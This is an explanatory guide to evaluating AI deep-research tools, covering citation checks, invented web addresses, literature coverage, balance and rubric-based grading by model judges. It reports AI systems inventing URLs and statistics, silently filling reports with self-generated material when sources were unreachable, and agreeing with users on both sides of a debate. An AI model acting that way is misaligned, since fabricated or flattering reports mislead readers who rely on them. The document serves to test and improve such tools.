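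A claim with several citations needs two checks, one of the sources together and one of each source separately. For example, "Trials in Kenya and Mexico found higher school attendance" might cite one article on each country. The two articles together support the claim, but a checker that tests each one against the whole claim would record two failed citations. *CompareDR* accepts such joint evidence as long as the judge doesn't have to fill in a missing step.

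The opposite problem occurs when a report attaches five sources to a claim and only one supports it. The claim passes the joint check, but the reader may have to open all five sources to find the right one. Reporting both results shows which problem a tool tends to have.

### Invented and expired web addresses

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether the web addresses in AI answers exist. It used stored answers from ten systems to the questions in DeepResearch Bench, the cross-field benchmark. It collected another 168,021 addresses by putting questions written by experts in 32 fields to three models with ordinary web search. All the systems date from 2025 or earlier.

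A program requested each address. If the request failed, the program looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A saved copy from any date meant that the page had once existed and the link had expired. If the archive had no copy, Rao and colleagues classed the address as invented. These are the results for five of the ten systems:

| System | Addresses | Invented | Expired |
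|---|---|---|---|
| Google's deep-research tool (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI's deep-research tool | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |

Reports from Google's tool contained 113 web addresses on average, of which about 15 were invented, compared with one or two in a report from OpenAI's tool. The underlying language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, can't be the only cause, because it invented far fewer addresses when used with ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suspect that a model writing from many pages mixes their addresses into new ones, but they could not inspect the product to check.

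They also conclude that deep-research tools invent web addresses more often than models with ordinary search do (10.7% against 4.8%). But this difference mainly reflects Google's tool, which supplied nearly three quarters of the deep-research addresses. OpenAI's tool invented addresses less often than the average for ordinary search.

The main weakness of the archive test is that it counts some real addresses as invented, which pushes up the rates that Rao and colleagues describe as lower bounds. The Wayback Machine has no copy of many real pages, such as PDFs deep inside a ministry's website, and if one of these pages disappears, the test counts its address as invented. Social-science reports cite many working papers and government documents, so a tester should search for the title before calling an address invented. A log of the pages the tool opened is even better evidence, if the product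 provides one.

Academic publishers also complicate checking because many refuse automated requests. Depending on the model, 6.6% to 17.0% of the URLs in the expert-question test returned a refusal, mostly from scholarly sites such as ScienceDirect. Rao and colleagues did not count these as dead, and an audit with an automated browser found 99.7% of them live. A checker that did count them as dead would penalize a tool for citing journals instead of blogs, which would be especially unfair to a purpose-built agent that searches only scholarly work.

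How a study counts links to a single website can change the failure rate even more. Reddit, which also limits automated checks, supplied 18.2% of GPT-5.1's URLs. Rao and colleagues checked some of these by hand and counted them all as live, which gave the model a failure rate of 8.5%. Counting them all as dead would have raised the rate to 26.7%.

Rao and colleagues wrote a small program, urlhealth, that sorts web addresses into live, dead, probably invented and unknown. Three models answered 435 questions, used the program to check their own addresses, and replaced the bad ones over several rounds. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.6% figure may be too low, since the paper elsewhere classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses as invented. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, kept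 proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

The program has 83 lines of code, so almost anyone building an agent could add something similar. An agent's lead in working links is therefore a poor reason to prefer it. The program also doesn't check what a page contains, so a model can pass by replacing a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the claim.

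### DeepTRACE's two matrices

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also checked the contents of the pages. For each report, they built two matrices with one row per statement and one column per source. The citation matrix, *C*, has a 1 where a statement cites a source and a 0 elsewhere. The support matrix, *S*, has a 1 where a source supports a statement, whether or not the statement cites it. They used GPT-5 as a judge to fill in *S*.

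Here is a small example with both matrices in one table:

| | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | cited, supports | supports | supports |
| Statement 2 | cited | – | – |
| Statement 3 | supports | cited | cited, supports |

Two of the measures follow from multiplying the matrices cell by cell and adding up the results:

citation accuracy = Σ(*C* × *S*) ÷ Σ*C* = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

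citation thoroughness = Σ(*C* × *S*) ÷ Σ*S* = 2 ÷ 5 = 40%

Thoroughness is the share of supporting statement-source pairs that the report cites. A low score isn't always a fault. For example, Statement 1 already cites a source that supports it, so a reader hardly needs the other two.

A third measure is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports. In the example, this is one in three, because no listed source supports statement 2. Unlike the share of unsupported claims defined earlier, this measure does not count a statement with the wrong citation if another listed source supports it.

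The audit used 303 questions. Of these, 168 came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied the other 135. Scripts entered the questions on the products' websites, and the results date from August 27, 2025:

| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Statements without support from any listed source | One-sided answers |
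|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

OpenAI's tool did best on every measure in the table. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues label it GPT-5, although it may still have been running on o3.

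Some of the other numbers are hard to believe. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, so at 58% accuracy three or four of them should have been accurate. Yet its reports averaged only about seven relevant statements, and 97.5% of those had no support. Nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the judge labelled irrelevant, a label meant for introductions and closing remarks. Gemini's reports averaged 33 sources but only 24 statements, so the scripts may have missed part of the text. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the discussion. The audit's measures are worth reusing, but its scores are weak evidence of how well the products performed, even in August 2025.

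### One-sided answers to debate questions

The last column of the table covers only the ProCon questions, which assume one side of a debate, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for the assumed position and one against it.

Most of the deep-research answers failed this test. Some may have failed only because the user asked for reasons for one side. But passing was also easy, because a long report needed only one opposing statement. OpenAI's tool did better with deep research than with ordinary search, perhaps partly because its deep-research reports were longer, with four times as many statements.

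Deep research reduced overconfidence. For each deep-research product, fewer than 20% of answers were both one-sided and worded with the highest level of confidence.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also asked OpenAI's tool about the same debate from both sides, and it agreed with the user each time. A tester can do the same with "Why do cash grants discourage work?" and "Why don't cash grants discourage work?" The same evidence bears on both questions, so the two reports should reach the same conclusion. Citation checks can't detect this failure, because a tool could cite real studies accurately in both reports and still reach opposite conclusions.

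### Working links and unsupported claims

*DeepResearch Bench* measures citations on 100 tasks in 22 fields with a method called FACT. A language model extracts pairs of statements and web addresses from each report and removes duplicates. A judge then decides whether each page supports its statement. FACT gives citation accuracy and the number of effective citations, meaning those whose page supports the statement.

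Citation accuracy and the number of usable citations can favor different tools. A report with 18 good citations out of 20 has an accuracy of 90%, while one with 75 out of 100 has an accuracy of 75% but gives the reader about four times as many usable citations. Neither measure includes claims without a citation. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for this gap.

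*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) presents a more detailed benchmark, with 419 checklist items for 100 tasks. OpenAI's tool, running on o3, had the highest citation accuracy at 66%, according to the technology news site The Decoder, which calls the measure factual accuracy. But Google's tool came first for overall report quality.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a single citation score can hide: whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether the page supports the facts in the sentence. The paper calls the third measure factual accuracy too, but it measures citation accuracy. The researchers ran 14 language models in their own research agent, so the results below describe the models, not the vendors' deep-research products.

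| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Someone who clicked a few links in a report would find almost nothing wrong with any of these models. Newer models also don't necessarily cite better, since GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 in the table and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5. However, each model may have received only 30 questions. Onweller and colleagues mention 130, but the percentages of questions on which the models produced cited reports fit 30 per model, not 130.

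Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times the agent could use its tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the claim fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. They think the models get overloaded and mix up facts from different pages.

If that is right, giving an agent a large search budget could lower its score. This doesn't contradict Chaganti's finding that a small model cited more accurately when given longer extracts, because longer extracts add text from each paper rather than more papers.

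The checking method may also have lowered the scores. The judge that rated topical relevance received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. If the judge that checked facts received the same extract, it would have rejected correct claims taken from the results section of a long article.

### Why the scores disagree

The way a checker splits a report can by itself change the report's score. In the example about the trial of 2,000 households, one of the sentence's four claims has full support. A checker that grades each claim separately gives the sentence 25%, while one that grades whole sentences gives it zero.

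The rule for pairing citations with sentences has an even larger effect. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a five-sentence paragraph has one citation, at the end, and the source supports only the last sentence. Under their rule, citation coverage is 100% and citation accuracy is 20%. If the citation covers only the sentence it follows, coverage is 20% and accuracy is 100%.

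Checkers also differ in which claims they count. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) scored one set of reports in two ways. AI-Q, Nvidia's open-source research agent, wrote the reports in response to 50 questions from DeepResearch Bench. Citation precision, which grades only the citations present, was 87.6%. Citation recall, which also counts sentences that need a citation but lack one, was 64.5%. In the terms used earlier, citation recall is roughly citation accuracy multiplied by citation coverage.

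The labels can even change which system wins. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) checked 77,272 claims by four AI agents and marked some as partially verified and others as not applicable. The percentages below come from its counts under three scoring rules:

| Agent | Verified only | Verified or partially verified | Same, without "not applicable" claims |
|---|---|---|---|
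| Codex | 47.4% | 73.9% | 91.4% |
| Claude | 37.3% | 79.8% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek | 45.8% | 81.2% | 89.9% |
| Qwen | 44.0% | 81.5% | 91.2% |

Codex comes first under the first rule, last under the second and first again under the third. The evidence refuted fewer than 2% of each agent's claims, so most of the disagreement is about how to treat claims with incomplete support. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* puts weak support, missing evidence and unrelated sources under one label, "insufficient," so readers can't recalculate the score under a more lenient rule. Publishing the count for every label avoids this problem.

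The studies also differ in their model judges and in how they checked them against human judgment. DeepTRACE used GPT-5, whose verdicts on whether sources supported claims correlated at 0.62 with human labels in 100 test cases. Hirsch and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5 mini, and their whole procedure matched the agreed human label for 76% of 50 sentences. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

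A score from DeepTRACE therefore can't be compared with one from FACT or *Cited but Not Verified*. To compare a purpose-built agent with a commercial tool, the tester has to run the same checker, with the same rules and judge, on reports from both.

### Tracing an error to the step that caused it

A builder can't tell from citation scores what to fix. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) argues for checking the planning and summarizing steps as well as the finished report. Hirsch and colleagues did something similar with three open-source systems on 20 questions. In such systems, a searcher agent extracts or summarizes web pages, a researcher agent turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator agent directs the work and assembles the report.

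Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with the material that this agent had received. They looked for four kinds of error:

- The material doesn't support the sentence, which they call a hallucination.
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- The material had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- The agent kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

This comparison needs a record of what passed between the agents, which a builder has but a customer of a commercial tool usually doesn't. The record contains every web address the search returned, so it can also be used to check whether a cited address was invented.

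To find the source of an error in the final report, Hirsch and colleagues started with the orchestrator and worked backward until they found an agent that had made a mistake. For AI-Q, they found:

| Part of AI-Q | Its own sentences or extracts with a mistake | Share of errors in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher: extracts from one page | 3.8% | – |
| Searcher: summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
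| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

Most of the final errors were traced to the orchestrator, even though it made fewer mistakes than the researcher. This is partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. It is also because the tracing method checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first mistake. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

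About 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited its internal notes instead of the sources. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small open model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source, and 95% of its final errors were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues attribute this to the weaker model, but they did not test the same system with a stronger one.

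In all three systems, the agents were most reliable when they worked on one page at a time. This suggests that a social-science agent should extract each study's findings separately and keep them linked to that study until the final draft. ImpactAI's database of trial results works in a similar way.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs on AI-Q. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original extracts from the cited pages, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70% without lowering the quality score. The standard errors were three to four points, so the improvement in recall is promising but uncertain. The first repair raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, and the second raised it to 91.0%.

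Wu (2026), who also worked on DeepTRACE, made a larger change to the writing step in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*. Wu built a report writer, ClaimWriter, and a checker, ClaimProbe, which splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the system retrieved. ClaimProbe measures hallucinations, claims attributed to the wrong source, the state of the citations, and recall of the necessary facts. Wu found that strong systems could leave out key evidence and misattribute claims without any change in their scores on general rubrics.

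ClaimWriter extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline based on the question, and drafts each section from claims that are still linked to their sources. Wu added it to three existing research systems and changed nothing else. Hallucinations fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, recall of necessary facts rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, and overall report quality stayed about the same.

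Because the searches didn't change, the facts that ClaimWriter added must have been in material the old writers hadn't used. In Chaganti's test, though, the search was the weak point. A builder should therefore find out which step loses the evidence before deciding what to improve.

Wu designed both the checker, ClaimProbe, and the writer, ClaimWriter. Both treat a report as a set of claims linked to sources, so ClaimWriter's reports may do better on ClaimProbe than they would on another checker. ClaimProbe also compares claims only with the retrieved evidence, so if the search returns an outdated working paper, a report that repeats its estimates passes.

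ClaimWriter makes such a report easier to correct. When Wu changed the sources, ClaimWriter carried more of the changed facts into the revised report than other updating methods did, and at a lower cost. A builder could use it to replace estimates from working papers when the journal versions appear.

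## Judging whether a report covers the literature and weighs it fairly

Citation checks can't detect evidence that a report leaves out. Suppose 12 good studies test whether cash grants reduce how much people work, and eight find that they do. A report that accurately describes only the other four would have a citation accuracy of 100%, but a reader would wrongly conclude that cash grants don't reduce work.

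A report can also include every study and weigh them badly. Suppose six small trials each find that adults who received grants worked one hour less a week, with a 95% confidence interval from three hours less to one hour more. Two large trials find the same drop with an interval from 1.6 to 0.4 hours less. A report that merely counts studies would say that six of the eight trials found no effect. But each small trial has a standard error of about one hour, so pooling just those six gives:

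standard error = 1 ÷ √6 = 0.41 hours

95% interval = −1 ± 1.96 × 0.41 = −1.8 to −0.2 hours

If the true effect is the same everywhere, the six trials that "found no effect" together provide good evidence that there is one. Adding the two large trials narrows the interval to a reduction of 0.6 to 1.4 hours.

### What to check

The tester starts with a list of key studies and calculates recall separately for each kind of result. In the example with 12 studies, a report that cites all eight studies showing a drop and none of the other four has an overall recall of 67%. A report that cites six of the eight and two of the four has the same overall recall. When calculated separately, recall is 100% and 0% for the first report, and 75% and 50% for the second.

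Graders then compare the report's conclusion with the reference answer, marking direction and size separately. They should grade the summary as well as the body, because many people read only the summary and it may omit a qualification that the body includes.

The tester can sort the citations by source type, as Wheeler did for his report on police stress, but should also note which source supports each key claim. A report that cites 40 journal articles and five blogs may still rely on a blog for its main conclusion. A blog may be good enough for the date a program began, but not for the program's effect on wages.

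Finally, graders check whether the report says how certain its answer is and includes the main opposing findings. The report must give the strongest opposing finding and explain how it affects the conclusion, which is a stricter rule than DeepTRACE's test for one-sided answers.

### Published surveys as the answer key

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured recall in *ReportBench* against the bibliographies of published surveys. They collected 678 peer-reviewed surveys from the preprint site arXiv, chose 100 across ten fields, and had a language model turn each into a research request with a cut-off date. Some tools ignored the date and found the original survey, so each request also included an instruction not to cite it. A program compared the titles of the works in each report with the survey's reference list.

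The runs date from July 2025. The last row shows o3, the model behind OpenAI's tool at the time, with ordinary search tools and at most five tool calls.

| System | References per report | Share of them on the survey's list | Recall of the list | Cited statements that match their source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep-research tool | 9.9 | 38.5% | 3.3% | 78.9% |
| Google's deep-research tool | 32.4 | 14.5% | 3.6% | 72.9% |
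| o3 with search tools | 12.3 | 29.9% | 3.1% | 31.4% |

All three systems had nearly the same recall, but o3 with search tools did far worse at matching statements to sources. Citation accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much of the literature a system has found.

OpenAI's tool included only 3% of the surveys' references, partly because its reports were short. The surveys averaged 153 references, so a report with ten could include at most about 6.5% of them, and the tool included roughly half of that. Google's tool could have included about 21% with its 32 references but included only 3.6%. These figures are rough because the surveys vary in length.

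A survey's whole bibliography is an unfair target for a short report, because surveys also cite works for background and methods, and often cite several for the same point. *ReportBench* treats recall as a secondary signal for this reason. People also disagree about what to include. In the Behavioural Insights Team's trial, either reviewer would have had a recall of only about 20% measured against the other's list. Although one of them had used AI tools, the low overlap still suggests that 100% is the wrong standard.

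A report scored against a bibliography also gets no credit for using a good review. A report on child stunting could cite the meta-analysis by Manley and colleagues, which includes 41 estimates, and still score close to zero against a list of the original studies.

A fairer list contains only the studies that could change the answer, such as the largest trials, the best-known studies that disagree, and the main reviews. The tester can record whether the report cites each study directly or covers it through a review. Someone who needs a tool to find every study for a systematic review should still test it against the full list of included studies, and a recall of 3% is too low for that purpose.

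### Counting findings instead of references

*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks whether reports contain the findings of expert-written review articles, regardless of which sources the reports cite. It has 132 tasks in 22 fields and 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, about 71 per task. Experts spent more than 400 hours revising the criteria.

Each criterion contains the expected answer. For example, a report has to say that small cities lose workers because the available jobs don't match, and gets no credit for merely "giving reasons" for the loss. This makes the test stricter than the topic checklists in *LiveResearchBench*.

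Information recall is the share of these factual criteria that a report meets. Separate scores cover analysis and presentation. The systems date from November 2025:

| Deep-research tool | Information recall | Analysis | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o3) | 40.0% | 49.9% | 89.2% |
| Google (Gemini 3 Pro) | 39.1% | 48.9% | 91.9% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 34.9% | 51.9% | 90.2% |
| Grok | 33.5% | 42.5% | 91.4% |
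| Perplexity | 33.1% | 44.5% | 79.3% |

The tools missed at least 60% of the expected facts but met most of the criteria for presentation. A reader who judges a report by its structure and clarity would therefore badly overestimate how complete it is.

The 40% isn't directly comparable to the 3% from *ReportBench*, because the tasks differ and a report can state a finding without citing the survey's source for it. The criteria for each task also come from a single article, so a report gets no credit if it includes a study that the article overlooked.

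The researchers found that no tool's performance differed significantly between fields. This is mildly encouraging for social science, but with an average of six tasks per field, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Developers still use the benchmark. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) used it in September to compare a new agent with the tools from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but left out FACT, the citation check from the original DeepResearch Bench. The highest score on a later leaderboard, Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II*, is 56.1%, compared with a best overall score of 45.4% in the 2026 paper. Coverage has probably improved, although the leaderboard uses slightly fewer tasks and criteria, and its headline score covers more than information recall.

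### Breadth and depth in newer models

A single recall score doesn't show whether a report covers many subjects briefly or a few in detail. In October 2026, Huang, Yan and colleagues measured breadth and depth separately in *DRBench Pro*. They built trees of linked facts from Wikipedia, starting from articles such as the one on Grameen Bank, the microlender. They wrote 144 research requests, each with about 306 facts to look for in the resulting report.

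For a fact with others branching off it, the breadth score is:

breadth = 0.6 × *x* + 0.4 × average breadth of its branches

Here *x* is 1 if the report contains the fact and 0 if it doesn't. If a fact has four branches and none of them branches further, a report that contains the fact and one branch scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. Depth gives the most weight to the branches that the report follows furthest. Where the report skips a link, later facts earn a quarter less credit. Overall coverage is the square root of breadth times depth.

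| System | Overall | Breadth | Depth | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with search | 57.0% | 53.1% | 61.9% | 5,273 |
| Grok 4.5 with search | 51.0% | 49.1% | 53.7% | 1,732 |
| o3 Deep Research | 49.5% | 45.8% | 54.3% | 5,298 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 47.8% | 43.1% | 54.0% | 4,447 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.1% | 40.0% | 54.1% | 8,987 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with search | 45.5% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 1,523 |

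OpenAI's 2025 deep-research model covered slightly more of the literature than the company's much newer GPT-5.6 Sol did with ordinary search, so a newer model doesn't guarantee better coverage. Among the models tested without a deep-research product, Claude Opus 5 did best, but an earlier Claude model had built the trees and written the questions. When the researchers rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, Claude's lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. The test did not include GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

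Reports with similar overall scores can differ widely in breadth and depth. On a question about the British television producer Lew Grade, Perplexity's tool scored 39% overall, with 27% for breadth and 55% for depth. Grok scored 40% overall, with 54% for breadth and 30% for depth. On cash transfers, the first kind of report could be a detailed account of Progresa, and the second a short survey of 20 countries.

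Length doesn't explain the ranking, although longer reports have more room for facts. Grok's reports were a fifth as long as Perplexity's and covered more. In a smaller test, seven models had to write about 1,200 words each. Qwen3.8 Max had been writing about 2,250 words, and its score fell from 49.1% to 43.3%, but it still beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by five points at almost the same length. A tester should publish word counts next to recall, and can also run the models again at a common length.

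*DRBench Pro* also compared what the seven models retrieved for 24 questions with what they included in their reports. The models omitted or only partly reported 47% of the facts that the retrieved material fully covered. The losses were greatest for detailed facts far from the main topic. Qwen3.8 Max kept 88% of the facts one link away from the starting article and 46% of those three links away. In a social-science report, such details might include the age group or region in which an effect holds.

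This doesn't contradict Chaganti's finding that the search was the weak point, because a model can cite a paper and still leave out most of its findings. A builder should measure recall after the search and again in the finished report to see which step needs work.

The main weakness of *DRBench Pro* for this purpose is that Wikipedia is a poor substitute for the research literature. A report can include every linked fact about Grameen Bank but omit whether microcredit reduces poverty and how strong the evidence is.

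### Contradictory sources

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handled conflicting evidence. They ran two open-source agents on the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench and used GPT-5 to examine the record of each run. Open Deep Research ran on GPT-5 and Step Deep Research on Step-3.5-Flash, so neither used the newest models.

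| Problem | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a contradiction or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
| Made claims that the retrieved evidence didn't support | 25 | 80 |
| Drifted away from the request | 51 | 7 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

In Open Deep Research, 9 of the 10 runs that mishandled conflicting sources also contained unsupported claims, compared with 16 of the other 90. There was no such link in Step Deep Research, where the figures were 18 of 23 and 62 of 77. Testers therefore need to check for contradictions directly rather than assume that citation checks will flag the same reports.

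The counts of ignored contradictions may also understate one-sidedness. If an agent's search never finds the opposing study, the record contains no conflict for a judge to notice.

One task was an economics question about whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year measurably affects its region. For the airport in Rapid City, South Dakota, a search result gave direct spending of $295 million, but the report gave $153 million and didn't mention the other figure. The two figures might be based on different years or definitions, which a good report would have explained.

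The same report gave rates of 0.0114 and 0.005 jobs per departing seat, depending on the type of airport. For 500,000 seats, these give 5,700 and 2,500 jobs, but the report's estimate was 1,560. It also included precise job numbers from studies that the agent could not open. A grader can catch the arithmetic error from the report alone, but needs the agent's log to discover that the agent hadn't read those studies.

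### When an agent can't get the material

Agents often can't read the sources they need, for example because of paywalls. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, by a team at the phone maker OPPO, provides evidence on what agents do when this happens. The team used about 1,000 reports to develop 14 categories of failure. Fabricated content was the largest category, at 19% of all failures found, and failure to gather enough outside information made up 16%. The percentage of reports that contained fabrications may be different.

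The two problems tended to occur together. In one case, Perplexity's tool was asked to review 20 years of research on corrosion inhibitors using data from publication databases. It planned 11 chapters, couldn't get into the databases, and filled the chapters with material that the model generated itself. A reader would have seen a complete report with no sign that the data were missing.

Some of this fabrication may come from prompts in the benchmark, FINDER, that call for more than a tool can deliver. One psychology prompt, about why people who want firm answers might accept misinformation, requires a paper of at least 6,000 words with methodology and results sections and at least 30 peer-reviewed references. A tool that runs no study can fill the results section with other people's findings or with invented ones.

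A tester can check how a tool handles articles it can't read in full by including a few questions that depend on a paywalled article with no free copy. The tester should give the report credit for stating that the tool relied on the abstract or couldn't find the estimate. If the report gives a precise number that is in the full text but not the abstract, the tester should look for another source of that number before concluding that the tool invented it.

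### Two invented reports on cash transfers

These checks can disagree, for example on the question about cash transfers and child stunting. The reference answer to that question contains five key findings: the direction of the average effect, its size, the wide range of results across programs, the uncertainty about unconditional cash alone, and the untested difference between South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

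Both of the following reports are invented for this example.

**Invented report A:** *Crosta and colleagues pooled randomized trials of unconditional cash transfers and could not rule out a zero effect on stunting. One estimate collected by Manley and colleagues was a rise of 11 percentage points.*

**Invented report B:** *Cash transfer programs probably reduce stunting. Manley and colleagues found an average drop of 3.15 percentage points, but individual estimates ranged from a drop of 10 points to a rise of 11. For unconditional cash alone, Crosta and colleagues could not rule out a zero effect. The estimated reduction was larger in South Asia than in sub-Saharan Africa, although the review did not test the difference directly.*

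Report B has swapped two digits, since the average drop was 1.35 points. If each report cites the right review for every claim, they score as follows:

| Check | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | 2 of 2 claims | 5 of 6 claims |
| Main reviews cited | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Key findings included | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Direction of the average effect | Missing | Correct |
| Size of the average effect | Missing | Wrong |
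| Uncertainty and opposing findings | One side only | Both sides |

Report A scores higher on citation accuracy and ties on recall of the main reviews, but a reader would probably conclude from it that cash doesn't help. It cites Manley and colleagues' least favorable estimate and leaves out their average. Only the checks on findings, direction and balance reveal this problem.

Report B is more useful to an official who wants to know whether these programs tend to reduce stunting, but it could do more harm in a budget calculation. It implies about 32 fewer cases of stunting per 1,000 children instead of 14, which would make the program look more than twice as cost-effective as it is. A reader can correct this error in a minute by checking the number against the abstract. Report A is harder to fix because the reader would have to know what it left out.

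## Grading open-ended reports with rubrics and model judges

To turn the checks on the two invented reports into a score, the tester has to decide how much each finding and each mistake counts. A rubric sets this out in advance as a list of weighted criteria for one question. A language model can then apply the rubric to hundreds of reports far more cheaply than experts can. But this model judge makes its own mistakes, and it may make more of them when grading one system's reports than another's.

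### Why long reports are hard to grade

Two good reports on the same question can emphasize different studies, so graders can't simply compare a report with one correct text. Experts also disagree about which report is better. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts to rank computer-science reports from six systems, including OpenAI's and Perplexity's tools. The experts read three reports at a time and could declare ties. Two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports only 55% of the time, though some of the disagreements were mild, with one expert declaring a tie and the other picking a winner.

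The experts also valued different qualities in the reports. One expert's rankings mostly followed relevance and completeness, while another's depended heavily on whether citations supported the claims. A bigger panel would reduce the influence of any one expert's preferences, but it wouldn't show which preferences suit a ministry that needs a correct number.

Length and polish can mislead a model judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry question about simulating an electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. One long, well-organized report covered the software in detail but spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A model judge could similarly overrate a report on cash grants and work because it includes ten pages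 on the history of welfare.

### Four ways to grade and what they cost

Testers can ask experts which report they prefer. Hwang and colleagues paid experts about $31 an hour. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes and so cost about $25, which means 50 questions with two experts each would cost about $2,500. When the experts also rated relevance, completeness and citations, each set of three reports took 90 minutes.

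Hwang and colleagues also measured how well a model judge's scores agreed with the experts' preferences. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.40 for the order of the six systems but only 0.25 for individual reports. They recommend using preferences to rank systems, not to validate scores for single reports or criteria.

Having a model judge give each report one overall score is the cheapest option, but it leaves the definition of quality to the model. A third option is to compare each report with a reference report. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes DeepResearch Bench for using AI-generated reference reports. Any mistake or omission in the reference report becomes part of the standard, and a report that takes a different but valid approach may lose points.

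Rubrics take the most time to prepare. Sharma and colleagues spent more than 2,800 hours on a benchmark with 101 questions, or about 28 hours per question. The tester does this work once per question, however many systems and runs the test includes.

Chen and colleagues compared three of these options by giving eight model judges different aids and measuring how often they agreed with experts about which of two reports was better. These are the averages over the eight judges for two sets of deep-research reports:

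| What the judge received | DeepResearch Bench reports | Newer, formatted reports |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 55% | 42% |
| Reference material | 63% | 42% |
| A rubric | 71% | 48% |
| Both | 70% | 47% |

Judges also had to match the experts' ties, so random guessing would not necessarily score 50%. Rubrics helped more than reference material on both sets, but the judges still disagreed with the experts on about half of the newer reports. Reference material helped most on a separate task with one correct final answer, where agreement rose from 55% to 82%. For social science, this suggests putting the reference answer's findings into the criteria.

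Judges that compare two reports can also be sensitive to the order in which the reports appear. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two medical reviews, GPT-5.2 contradicted its first verdict for 56% of pairs. Testers who use such comparisons should run each pair in both orders.

### How ResearchRubrics scores a report

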